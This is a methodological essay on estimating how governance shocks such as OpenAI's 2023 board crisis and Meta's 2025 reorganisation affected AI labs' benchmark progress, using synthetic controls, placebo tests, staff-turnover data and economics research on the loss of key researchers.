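On 17 November 2023, the day of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's highest score to date in Epoch AI's table of September 2026 was 126.2. Anthropic's was the next highest at 121.1, while Google's was 114.7 and Meta's was 113.6. Any weighted average of the rivals' scores is therefore below 126.2, so the method cannot build a synthetic OpenAI.

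The California study had the same problem with New Hampshire, which sold the most cigarettes per person in every year before the law. The average squared gap between New Hampshire and its synthetic control in those years was 3,437, compared with about 3 for California. Abadie and colleagues advise against using the method when the match is this poor. They only needed to drop New Hampshire as a placebo, but here the lab under study is the one that can't be matched.

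Synthetic control software returns a set of weights even when no mix of rivals matches the lab well, because some set always comes closest. For OpenAI, it puts 100% of the weight on Anthropic, the nearest rival throughout. OpenAI's best score was 5.1 points above Anthropic's on the day of the dismissal and 2.3 points above it six months later. An analyst who ignored the initial gap could report that the crisis had helped OpenAI by 2.3 points, when its lead had in fact shrunk by 2.8 points.

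There is also very little history to match. Epoch's table has scores for all four labs only from 11 July 2023, when Anthropic released Claude 2, which leaves 129 days before the crisis. In that time, OpenAI and Google set no records of their own, and Anthropic and Meta set one each. California's series was also short, with 19 annual figures, but those figures changed over time.

The problem of level may not be permanent. By 1 September 2026 Anthropic's best score (162.5) was slightly above OpenAI's (161.7), so a weighted average of rivals could match OpenAI's level at the time of a later shock, such as the firings of October 2026.

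### Removing the difference in level

One fix is to match labs on changes in their scores and ignore differences in level. Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, study a version that first subtracts each lab's pre-event average from all of its scores. A rival that is always five points behind OpenAI then matches it perfectly.

The method fits the 129 days before the dismissal perfectly, but only because neither OpenAI nor Google released anything better between July and November, so both running bests stayed flat. Anthropic's and Meta's each rose once, so giving either lab any weight would worsen the fit. The method therefore puts 100% of the weight on Google, which gives an estimate that the crisis had lowered OpenAI's running best by 9.8 points after six months. Abadie warns that with few periods before the event, even a perfect fit can be spurious.

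Google is a particularly poor donor because it merged Google Brain with DeepMind only seven months before the crisis, and its rapid improvement in 2024 may partly result from that shock. Abadie advises removing donors that had large shocks that would not have affected the unit under study.

Subtracting averages does not remove every bias. Ferman and Pinto show that if the match is imperfect, the estimate is generally biased whenever the event is related to unobserved factors that affect the units differently, even with many years of data. For example, if rapid growth both strained OpenAI's board and changed the pace of its research, the estimated effect of the crisis would include part of the effect of growth.

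*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018) builds on ordinary difference-in-differences, which compares the change in the affected unit with the average change in the others and assumes that all of them would otherwise have moved in parallel. The synthetic version weights the donors so that their average runs parallel to the affected unit, though not necessarily at the same level. A penalty discourages putting all the weight on one donor. The method also gives more weight to the earlier dates that best predict the donors' later outcomes.

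The choice between these methods matters even for California, where the data are far better. Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimate that Proposition 99 cut annual cigarette sales by 27.4 packs per person with ordinary difference-in-differences (standard error 16.4), 19.8 with a synthetic control (7.7) and 13.4 with their own method (7.6).

The next table shows the results of applying four methods to OpenAI, with Anthropic, Google and Meta as donors. The figures are illustrative calculations from Epoch's September 2026 scores. Synthetic difference-in-differences uses the scores on the 17th of each month from July to November 2023 as the earlier data and analyses each later date separately.

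| Method | Weights | 6 months | 12 months | 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthetic control | All Anthropic | +2.3 | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Averages removed | All Google | −9.8 | −7.5 | −4.0 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | Over half Google, over a third Anthropic, the rest Meta | −7.6 | −6.1 | −1.8 |
| Plain comparison of gains | One third each | −6.4 | −5.1 | +0.1 |

The first row is wrong because it counts OpenAI's existing lead as an effect of the crisis. The other three all show a loss in the first year, but its size differs between them. There is so little history to choose weights from that the more elaborate methods have no real advantage over the last row, which is also much easier to check.

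### Comparing gains

The plain comparison takes each lab's gain in running best since 17 November 2023 and subtracts the average gain of the three rivals from OpenAI's:

difference(*t*) = OpenAI's gain(*t*) − (Anthropic's gain + Google's gain + Meta's gain) / 3

| Months after the dismissal | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Rivals' average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2.61 | +5.44 | +12.45 | +8.99 | +8.96 | −6.35 |
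| 12 | +10.45 | +13.22 | +17.97 | +15.40 | +15.53 | −5.08 |
| 13 | +16.48 | +13.22 | +20.44 | +15.40 | +16.35 | +0.13 |
| 18 | +20.87 | +20.73 | +29.91 | +19.46 | +23.37 | −2.50 |

After one year, the crisis would appear to have set OpenAI back about five points, equal to some ten months of progress at the pace of early 2024. A month later, it would appear to have had no effect, because OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024, exactly thirteen months after the dismissal. The difference went from −5.9 on the 16th to +0.1 on the 17th.

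No research programme recovers from a ten-month setback overnight. Scores rise in jumps, so a comparison on any one date depends on which lab has released a model most recently. The average difference over every day of the first year is −4.1 points, and this measure is less sensitive to single releases. But it combines the first months, when a loss of researchers could hardly have affected scores because of the pipeline lag, with later months, when it could have.

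The estimated difference of zero at thirteen months is no more trustworthy than the estimated losses. At that point, OpenAI was the only one of the four labs with reasoning models. Google's first in Epoch's table dates from January 2025 and Anthropic's from February. If OpenAI would have had both o1 and something better by December 2024 without the shock, its temporary lead in reasoning models hid a loss. By eighteen months, two of the three rivals had released reasoning models, and the difference was negative again.

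The result also depends on which version of the scores the analyst downloads. Epoch AI's older table, which covers models up to December 2025, gives −1.7 at six months, −4.2 at twelve and +1.7 at thirteen. The first of these is so much smaller mainly because the older table dates its high score for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 24 May 2024, a week after the six-month mark. On 24 May itself the older table gives −6.9. (Google's starting score there comes from PaLM, which Epoch lists as unreleased, but it is almost the same as the starting score in the newer table.)

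Abadie recommends leaving out one donor at a time to see whether the result depends on any one of them. Without Google, the differences at six, twelve and thirteen months are −4.6, −3.9 and +2.2. Without Anthropic, they are −8.1, −6.2 and −1.4. The first-year loss appears whichever donor is left out, but it is harder to interpret because all three rivals share a feature that OpenAI lacked.

### Rivals were catching up

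All three rivals started well behind OpenAI, and a lab that is behind can improve quickly by doing what the leader has already shown is possible. Google gained 12.5 points in six months, nearly five times as much as OpenAI. That brought it to 127.2, only one point above GPT-4's March 2023 score.

Economists have the same difficulty when they compare national incomes. Poorer countries may grow faster than richer ones without any change in policy, and Abadie notes that in such cases a good comparison has to match the level as well as the trend. Subtracting averages or comparing gains makes it possible to compute a synthetic control for OpenAI, but it removes the level, which would show whether the rival labs were suitable comparisons.

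As a rough adjustment, we can fit a straight line relating the three rivals' gains to their starting scores and extend it to OpenAI's starting score of 126.2. The line predicts a gain of 11.2 points at twelve months. OpenAI gained 10.5, so the adjustment shrinks its estimated loss from 5.1 points to 0.7.

| Months after the dismissal | Plain difference | After allowing for the starting score |
|---|---|---|
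| 6 | −6.4 | +0.3 |
| 12 | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| 13 | +0.1 | +5.7 |

The right-hand column shows that catching up could account for nearly all of the apparent loss in the first year. But it shouldn't be taken as a better estimate, because it rests on a line through three data points and extrapolates about five points beyond the highest of them. Synthetic controls are meant to prevent that kind of extrapolation.

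Another check is to pretend that the crisis happened earlier. Abadie did this with the 1990 reunification of Germany, moving it back to 1980, and found no sign of an effect until around the true date. For OpenAI, the earliest possible false date is 11 July 2023. Between then and the real dismissal, OpenAI gained nothing and its rivals gained 1.8 points on average. If that drift had continued, OpenAI would have lost 2.5 points against them in the first six months after the crisis and 5.1 in the first twelve, the same as the actual twelve-month loss.

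That match is partly luck. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, and starting the test on 19 July instead of 11 July would cut the drift from 1.8 points to 0.5. Four months of data are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that rivals had begun closing the gap before the board acted.

### How few labs limit the test

Even if these problems were solved and OpenAI had done worse than every rival, the result could not be statistically significant, because there are too few labs.

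The placebo *p*-value is the share of labs, including the affected one, whose gap is at least as extreme as the affected lab's. With *J* donors there are *J* + 1 labs in all, and the affected lab always counts itself. The smallest possible value is therefore

*p* = 1 / (*J* + 1)

| Donor labs | Smallest possible *p* |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.14 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 38 | 0.026 |

A placebo test needs at least nineteen donor labs to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Lei and Sudijono (2024) point out in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* that with fewer donors, the test has no power at that threshold. With three donors, the p-value could not fall below 0.25, even if OpenAI had shut down the day after the dismissal.

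With only four labs in the placebo test, *p* can only be 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1. At six months OpenAI's difference is −6.4, but treating Google as the affected lab gives +6.8, so two of the four labs, including OpenAI itself, are at least as extreme as OpenAI and *p* is 0.50. At twelve months OpenAI's −5.1 is slightly larger in magnitude than Google's +4.9, and *p* falls to 0.25. A month later OpenAI has the smallest difference of the four, and *p* is 1. A one-sided test, which counts only losses, would reduce OpenAI's *p* at six months to 0.25, the lowest value possible with four labs.

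The ratio that Abadie and colleagues used for California fails here. Once each lab's average is subtracted, Google and OpenAI match each other perfectly before the crisis, so the pre-crisis error that the ratio divides by is zero for both labs.

Epoch's table lists more than a dozen other organisations that had released a model by November 2023 and could be added as donors. But one of them is the software company Databricks, whose best model scored 88.8, more than 37 points below GPT-4. Adding such companies would lower the smallest possible *p*-value without adding any evidence about what a leading lab would have done. In one version of the California test, Abadie and colleagues kept only the placebo results for the 19 states they could match almost as well as California, even though this raised the smallest possible *p*-value from 0.026 to 0.05.

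One way around the limit is to subtract a random amount from the *p*-value, which keeps the rate of false alarms correct on average. Lei and Sudijono object that a researcher could keep drawing random numbers until one gave the desired result. They propose leaving out two units at a time instead of one, so that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of units. In simulations with 30 American states, their test often detected effects when the ordinary test could not, and the rate of false alarms stayed below the chosen threshold.

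It would help much less with four labs. For any given set of data with *N* units, if the threshold is below 1/*N*, the method guarantees only that the false alarm rate will not exceed 1/*N*. With four labs, that limit is 25%. The simulations suggest that the true rate is often lower, but they used states, which are far more numerous than AI labs and more alike.

All of these tests also start by assuming that the event was equally likely to strike any unit. It is hard to believe that every lab was as likely to have a board crisis as OpenAI, with its unusual nonprofit board. Lei and Sudijono show how to test how much this assumption matters. For California, the result stays significant until some states' chances differ from an equal share by a factor of about 1.4, which is a fairly small departure. The difference between OpenAI and a company with an ordinary board was probably larger.

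Synthetic difference-in-differences can produce a standard error from a single affected unit, but only by measuring how much the donors' results vary and assuming that the affected unit's results vary equally. Arkhangelsky and colleagues say that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable when only one unit is affected. This assumption is doubtful for AI labs, because in the thirteen months after the dismissal, OpenAI beat its own best score five times, while Meta beat its own only twice but by much larger margins.

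### When rivals are affected too

A synthetic control needs donors that the event did not touch. If the crisis also changed the rivals' scores, the comparison measures

estimate = effect on OpenAI − average effect on rivals

The rivals had at least two ways of being affected, and these push the estimate in opposite directions.

Rivals hired people who left OpenAI, as Anthropic did with John Schulman. If the crisis caused such moves and the people were valuable, it also raised rivals' scores. Subtracting those higher scores from OpenAI's overstates OpenAI's loss.

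Rivals also copied OpenAI's reasoning models, Google within about four months and Anthropic within about five, and this copying biases the estimated effect of the crisis towards zero. If the crisis delayed those models, rivals would have had to wait longer to copy them, so their scores would have suffered too and OpenAI's loss would look smaller than it was. If the crisis brought the models forward, rivals would have copied them sooner and OpenAI's gain would look smaller than it was.

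An invented example puts numbers on this.

| What happens | True effect on OpenAI | Average effect on rivals | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are unaffected | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Rivals hire OpenAI's staff | −3 | +1 | −4 |
| The crisis delays a technique that rivals copy | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Both of these | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| The crisis speeds up a technique that rivals copy | +3 | +1 | +2 |

The estimate in the fourth row is right only because two errors cancel out. Nobody outside the labs can tell which row describes OpenAI, because that depends on how much the departing staff contributed and whether the crisis changed the date of the first reasoning model.

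In other studies, researchers could tell which way the bias ran. In California, the main worry was that anti-smoking feeling would spread to other states, which would have made the law look less effective than it was. Smuggling would have made the law look more effective, since untaxed cigarettes would not appear in California's sales figures, but Abadie and colleagues judged that it would have had to be massive to explain their result. In the German case, Austria had the largest weight in the synthetic West Germany. Abadie reasons that if reunification also hurt Austria's economy, the estimated loss to West Germany is a lower bound. With AI labs, biases in both directions are plausible and neither is clearly larger, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

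The usual remedy is to drop any donors the event may have affected. But Abadie acknowledges that the donors most like the treated unit are often also the most exposed to the event. The labs good enough to compare with OpenAI were also the ones most able to hire its researchers and reproduce its methods.

Alibaba and the French company Mistral are possible substitutes because they seem less likely to have hired people from OpenAI. Using just those two gives differences of −2.1 points at six months, −5.6 at twelve and −0.2 at thirteen. The twelve- and thirteen-month differences are close to those from the American rivals. This is weak support for the earlier figures, because Alibaba and Mistral started about 14 points behind OpenAI and had even more catching up to do than the American rivals. They could also copy reasoning models once OpenAI had shown that they worked.

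### Meta's reorganisation

Meta is a useful second case because it started behind its rivals rather than ahead of them. Llama 4 Maverick was 11.6 points behind the frontier when Meta released it in April 2025, less than three months before regrouping its AI teams. By the time Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, the gap had fallen by almost half, to 6.0 points, but this comparison alone does not show that the reorganisation caused the change.

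The table gives illustrative figures from Epoch's September 2026 scores for those two days and several others.

| Date | What happened | Meta's best | Frontier | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Meta releases Llama 2-70B | 113.57 | 126.19 | 12.6 |
| 18 April 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3-70B | 122.56 | 127.61 | 5.1 |
| 23 July 2024 | Meta releases Llama 3.1-405B | 128.97 | 130.00 | 1.0 |
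| 6 April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 Maverick | 133.03 | 144.63 | 11.6 |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta reorganises | 133.03 | 147.51 | 14.5 |
| 7 April 2026 | The day before Muse Spark | 133.03 | 158.55 | 25.5 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark | 152.56 | 158.55 | 6.0 |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 Pro | 152.56 | 161.71 | 9.2 |
| 5 August 2026 | Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.16 | 162.48 | 7.3 |

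Comparing release days is fairer than comparing arbitrary dates, because a lab is always closest to the frontier on the day it releases a model. But the result depends heavily on which release is the starting point. Meta was only one point behind the frontier when it released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, and that gap had grown sixfold when it released Muse Spark in April 2026. The gap at Muse Spark's release was about the same as at the release of Llama 3-70B two years earlier.

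Llama 4 was an unusually weak point in Meta's record, and its weakness prompted the reorganisation. A lab that has just had its worst result will probably do better next time whether or not it changes its management, an effect known as regression to the mean. An analyst who measures progress from Llama 4 will therefore credit the reorganisation with some recovery that was likely anyway.

The gap in points also somewhat exaggerates Meta's improvement, because the frontier was moving faster by then. The frontier had passed Maverick's score 206 days before Maverick came out, and Muse Spark's score 141 days before Muse Spark came out. Measured in time, Meta closed about a third of the gap rather than half.

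Comparing gains works no better for Meta than for OpenAI. Measured from 30 June 2025, Meta's gain was 10.6 points below the average for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 7 April 2026, and 8.9 points above it the next day. A year after the reorganisation, it was 5.4 points above. Before the jump on 8 April, Meta had gone 367 days without beating its own best score, so anyone who ended a study in March 2026 would have concluded that the reorganisation had badly hurt Meta's progress.

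An ordinary synthetic control also fails for Meta, for the opposite reason to OpenAI's. On the day of the reorganisation, Meta's best score was below those of all three donor labs, and ten points below the lowest, Anthropic's. Adding weaker labs to the donor pool could close that gap, because several labs in Epoch's table had scores near Meta's in mid-2025 (Mistral's best was 135.3). But few of those labs had anything like Meta's money, so they could not be used to estimate how far Meta would have recovered without new management.

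Even a perfect match could not separate the effect of the reorganisation from that of the jump in spending and hiring that came with it. A lab that can suddenly afford more chips and researchers would probably improve under almost any structure. Meta's hiring may also have lowered the later scores of the donor labs it recruited from, which would make its recovery look stronger than it was.

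## Staff losses, hiring and evidence from other fields

Meta's scores cannot show how much any one person or team mattered. Economists have measured this more successfully in other fields, where deaths, illnesses and mass dismissals removed people for reasons that had little to do with how well their work was going.

### Scientists and inventors who died

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly. From 10,349 elite scientists in the United States, they identified 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They excluded 136 of these because colleagues could have anticipated their deaths. They then compared each surviving coauthor with a similar scientist whose own star collaborator was still alive.

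Across 5,267 pairs of a star scientist and a coauthor, the coauthors' output fell by 5 to 8% after the star's death and did not recover. The researchers measured output by counting publications, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals. The fall became statistically significant only after three or four years. Output fell by about 12% for coauthors who worked on the topics closest to the star's, but it fell no more for those who worked in the same place as the star than for those elsewhere. As a check, the researchers gave the comparison scientists invented dates for a star's death, and the estimated effect was close to zero.

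Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied the deaths of 4,714 American inventors aged 60 or younger, most of them not stars. They paired each one with a living inventor of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and followed the co-inventors of both groups through tax and patent records. Eight years after a death, the dead inventor's co-inventors were earning 4% less than the comparison group and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations.

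The decline was gradual, for a reason similar to the pipeline lag at AI labs. Even if losing a partner immediately halves an inventor's chance of a breakthrough, the inventor's patent count hardly changes that year, because most of that year's patents come from work already done. The effect appeared sooner in technologies where inventors patent quickly.

After an inventor died, their co-inventors produced fewer patents. Most of the fall came from the loss of joint work with the inventor, a partner they had learned to work with. Colleagues who had never shared a patent with the inventor did not produce fewer patents. In firms with fewer than 2,000 employees, they produced slightly more, perhaps because the death gave them a better chance of promotion and resources.

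### Absent chief executives and dead presidents

The best evidence on chief executives comes from their hospital stays. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked Danish health records to the accounts of 12,753 firms from 1996 to 2012. When a chief executive spent ten days in hospital, the firm's operating profitability fell by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. The effect was about half as large for other senior managers. It was larger in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated staff, traits that AI labs seem to share. The result also held for illnesses that stress does not cause, so poor profits probably did not cause the hospital stays.

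This is hard to apply to OpenAI's five days without a settled chief executive, because a hospital stay usually means a much longer absence. Bennedsen and colleagues report that employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for employees with no hospital stay. The comparison is also limited because profit responds faster than model capability.

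Losing a chief executive can also be good for a company. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) concludes from deaths of chief executives that many had been reducing shareholder value. Share prices tended to rise when an elderly chief executive died.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, found a way to test for effects that may go in either direction. They took 57 national leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents, and compared each country's economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after. The average change was −0.1 percentage points a year, which is almost nothing. But individual countries' growth often changed a great deal, for better or worse. To test whether the changes were unusually large, they calculated

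*J* = (1/*Z*) Σ (after − before)² / (2*σ*²/*T*)

where *Z* is the number of deaths, *T* is five years and *σ*² is the normal variance of annual growth in that leader's country. If leaders make no difference, *J* should be about 1. It was 1.31, which implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

The same test suits governance shocks, which can also help or harm, but it needs many events. With only the ten AI shocks that meet the inclusion rule, *J* would have to exceed about 1.83 to reach the usual 5% threshold, even if the analyst knew exactly how much each lab's progress normally varies.

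Jones and Olken found the effect only in autocracies, especially those without political parties. Splitting 57 deaths into two groups leaves few in each, so the study could have missed a modest effect in democracies. Still, a change of chief executive would plausibly matter most at a lab where nobody can overrule the person in charge.

### The dismissals of 1933

A governance shock can remove a whole group of people, whereas deaths usually remove one person at a time. The nearest parallel is the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish scientists and political opponents from universities, which began in Germany in 1933 and later extended to Austria. About 15% of scientists lost their posts, including Albert Einstein, Max Born and Fritz Haber.

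*Invest in brains, not buildings, to raise scientific output and impact* (Waldinger, 2012) compared departments that lost staff with departments that did not, and then compared departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing with those that did not.

| Loss | Short-run fall in a department's output | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of staff | 0.21 standard deviations | Still visible almost 50 years later |
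| 10% of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961 |

The scientists who stayed were not generally less productive afterwards. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, found that even very good scientists had not affected the output of their local colleagues. But according to Jaravel and colleagues, other work by Waldinger found that losing a coauthor of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry. The departments seem to have suffered mostly because they lost the dismissed scientists' own work and the universities did not find equally good replacements.

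The results are similar across three very different groups of researchers. Losing a colleague harms the work of direct collaborators for years but hardly affects that of people who only worked nearby.

### What carries over to an AI lab

These effects are real but small compared with what anyone can measure at an AI lab. In a hypothetical example, a lab of 500 researchers loses a research leader whose own work is worth that of ten others. The 50 people who worked closely with the leader each become 8% less productive, which is equivalent to losing another four researchers. The total loss is 14 out of 500, or 2.8%. If capability grows in proportion to research output, the lab will fall about ten days further behind each year. It would take nine years to fall 3.1 months behind, the smallest delay detectable in the frontier's scores at the start of 2027. If 50 average researchers left and the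 lab replaced none of them, it would fall that far behind in about two and a half years.

This arithmetic could badly understate the effect of losing someone who chooses what the lab works on. The essay *Is OpenAI OK?*, from the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, credits OpenAI's early success to "taste". On this view, a few people bet heavily on training ever larger models while better-funded competitors did not. Someone may make a contribution like that only once in a career, and it would barely change an average over thousands of publications. Such contributions are also very hard to identify in advance, so the argument is difficult to test.

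The delays are probably shorter at AI labs. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that one reason for the lag of three or four years is that medical research grants last about that long. AI labs do not wait for grants, and they release models much more often than most inventors file patents. I expect the effect of losing a researcher to show within one to three years.

Waldinger's comparison of people with buildings probably does not carry over to AI labs, because training a large model requires a great many chips, whereas a chemist can move to another building. Waldinger warns that science has come to depend far more on expensive equipment since the 1930s, and Azoulay and colleagues give a similar caution about their own results. A lab that keeps its chips can keep enlarging its models with a weaker staff, at least for a while.

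AI-written code makes the old estimates even harder to apply. METR's guess that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic implies that a growing share of research output would continue after an employee left. But SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers, reports that AI has moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it, and that one senior engineer can now do work that used to take five or six specialists. Losing an average programmer should therefore set a lab back less than it did in 2023, while losing someone who directs a large team of AI agents could set it back more.

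The biggest difference between a death and a resignation is that a researcher who resigns from OpenAI may be working at Anthropic a month later. Studies of deaths measure what the old team loses, but not what a rival gains. The German dismissals are a better guide to that gain. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. The émigrés brought about this increase mainly by drawing new researchers into their fields, which takes time.

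Researchers also move in groups. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who had worked together often moved to the same new firm after a bankruptcy, and that those who did became more productive. This suggests that a team that leaves together keeps much of its value, so the new lab may gain about as much as the old lab loses.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that after a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, but outsiders published markedly more, and the outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. A lab could lose its best-known researcher and end up with better ideas.

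### Counting who leaves

Using any of these estimates requires knowing how many people left and how many would have left anyway. Labs seldom publish this, so most figures come from profiles on sites such as LinkedIn.

The two main sets of figures measure different things. SignalFire (2025) calculated the share of new employees who stayed at least two years. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), Zeki Data, a British company, counted how many researchers and engineers joined for each one who left.

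| Lab | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Joiners per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 in 2025 |

DeepMind comes second in one column and last in the other, partly because its Zeki figure is more recent, but the second column also depends on how fast a lab is hiring. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year. If one hires 200 a year and the other 2,000, their ratios of hires to departures are 2 and 20, even though researchers are equally likely to leave either lab. DeepMind's ratio was about 12 in the second quarter of 2023, and slower hiring could explain much of the fall since.

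If an analyst also knows how fast a lab is growing, the ratio gives a rough departure rate:

leavers as a share of starting staff = growth / (joiners per leaver − 1)

Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic since 2022. With these growth rates, the formula gives departure rates of about 21% a year for OpenAI and 7% for Anthropic. SignalFire's two-year figures work out to about 18% and 11% a year. The two sets of estimates are fairly close given that they cover different jobs and years, and both show people leaving OpenAI faster.

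To judge whether a wave of resignations is unusual, researchers need to know the normal departure rate. At 18% a year, a company with 770 employees, as OpenAI had in November 2023, would lose about 12 people in an average month. Even if employees left independently of one another, it would lose 18 or more in about one month in twenty. A dozen departures from OpenAI in a month would therefore be normal turnover, unless the people who left were unusually important.

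SignalFire's 67% figure cannot show whether the board crisis drove people away, because it combines 2023 and 2024. Testing that would require monthly departures before and after 17 November 2023. The figure also covers all employees, including many who do no research. In its 2026 report, SignalFire found that recruiters and other human resources staff, finance staff and lawyers made up almost 17% of the workforce at six leading labs. That report gives no new retention rates for individual labs.

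Profile data can also be inaccurate because, as SignalFire warns, people write their own profiles and may give wrong or incomplete dates. Many people announce a new job at once but take months to update their profile if they leave without one lined up. The latest quarter will then show too few departures, and a recent shock will look milder than it was. An analyst can check for this by saving the data now and counting that quarter's departures again a year later.

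Zeki's data cover 20,900 people at ten companies but leave out managers and executives, so they would not show Demis Hassabis giving up day-to-day control of DeepMind in August 2026.

DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and related systems, although Nolan reports a net loss. Nolan's conclusion is based on these specialists making up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners. If two people joined for each one who left, then for every 100 leavers DeepMind lost about 19 of these specialists and gained about 31. Their share of the staff may still have fallen.

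The same lab can rank worst on one measure and best on another. Meta came last in SignalFire's retention figures of May 2025. Three months later, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported another SignalFire study in which two engineers had joined Meta for each one who left.

Job advertisements can show a lab's plans before anyone is hired. A lab that loses its safety team and advertises no safety jobs for six months probably does not intend to rebuild the team. But one advertisement may lead to twenty hires or none, and labs often approach famous researchers privately. Advertisements can also misstate how much experience a company wants. SignalFire found technology companies advertising junior jobs and then giving them to experienced people.

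### Tracing names on author lists

Author lists show who worked on a particular model, which profile data rarely do. For example, the 2021 paper on DeepMind's protein system AlphaFold2 lists 29 authors. By August 2026, 13 of them (45%) had left DeepMind, according to Zeki's count in Nolan, who describes the losses as heavy.

That total is also close to what ordinary turnover would produce. If DeepMind kept 78% of its staff over each two-year period, it would keep about 54% over five years, and 13 of the 29 authors would have left. The timing is more unusual than the total. In the summer of 2026, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had also worked on AlphaFold, followed John Jumper to Anthropic. Normal turnover among the remaining authors would have been about one departure every five months.

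For OpenAI's board crisis, an analyst could start by comparing the contributors named in the GPT-4 report of March 2023 with those named in a later document, such as the GPT-4o system card of August 2024. A system card describes a model's abilities and safety tests. The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison works.

| Outcome for people on the first list | Number |
|---|---|
| Also on the later list | 110 |
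| Missing, but still at the company | 25 |
| Missing, and known to have left | 40 |
| Missing, with no usable profile | 25 |
| Total | 200 |

Comparing the lists alone would suggest that 90 of the 200 people, or 45%, had left. By checking profiles, the analyst can trace 175 of the 200, or 87.5%. The true share of departures lies between 20%, if everyone without a profile stayed, and 32.5%, if they all left. Reporting the whole range is better than dropping the 25 untraced people, because people who leave may be more or less likely than others to keep a public profile.

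A name missing from a later paper is an especially unreliable sign that someone has left when a company moves people between projects. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind reassigned most of the AlphaFold2 authors in the year before July 2026. Anyone comparing the author lists of the AlphaFold2 paper and a later protein paper could easily conclude that nearly the whole team had quit.

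Contributor lists also make it hard to tell when people left. GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022, according to *Is OpenAI OK?*, so some contributors may have left OpenAI well before the board crisis. A later list can include people who worked on the model but left before the list was published. Some lists are published late or never. DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, which will make its recent departures harder to trace than its older ones.

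### Does losing safety staff slow a lab down?

People disagree about how losing safety researchers affects a lab's pace. Some expect the lab to move faster, because safety researchers use chips and delay releases. Others expect a lab that drives them out to fall behind eventually, because their work often makes models more useful.

The best example for the second view is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Safety-minded researchers at OpenAI helped develop it, and it made chatbots far more useful. *Is OpenAI OK?* argues that a company that wants better models should therefore hire safety researchers, and that companies pushing them out are "eating their seed-corn". The essay accepts that doing without safety researchers may speed up releases in the short run.

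One great success is weak evidence about the average safety project, since people remember the method that worked and forget those that led nowhere. Any lab can also use a method once researchers publish it. If OpenAI lost the people who would have invented the next important method, it could wait for Anthropic to publish it and fall behind by only a few months. The loss would be greater if nobody invented or published the method.

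The small size of safety teams also weakens the first view. By Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI lost about 14 long-term safety staff, equal to under 2% of its workforce at the time of the board crisis. Their departure frees their salaries and chips, and perhaps removes some objections to an early release, but it does not give the lab 14 more people to work on capability. Unless the team had a large share of the computing power, most of any gain in speed would have to come from looser checks.

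The two views make different predictions:

| Measurement | If safety staff were slowing the lab | If safety staff were improving its models |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the end of training to release | Falls more than at other labs | No particular change |
| Best score in the first year | Rises relative to other labs | Little change |
| Best score after two or three years | Stays level or ahead | Falls behind |
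| Source of new training methods | Still the lab itself | More often labs that hired its safety staff |

The first row is the most direct test of whether checks became looser. GPT-4 was released about seven months after its training ended. If OpenAI's interval for similar models had fallen to two months after its safety team broke up, while other labs' intervals stayed the same, the first view would look much stronger. But labs seldom say when training ended, and competition could shorten testing at every lab.

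The last row is the best test of the second view, because benchmark scores after three years will reflect many other changes. An analyst could list the main training methods used in a lab's new models and trace who developed them. If former OpenAI safety researchers kept inventing methods at Anthropic that OpenAI later adopted, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had lost something valuable.

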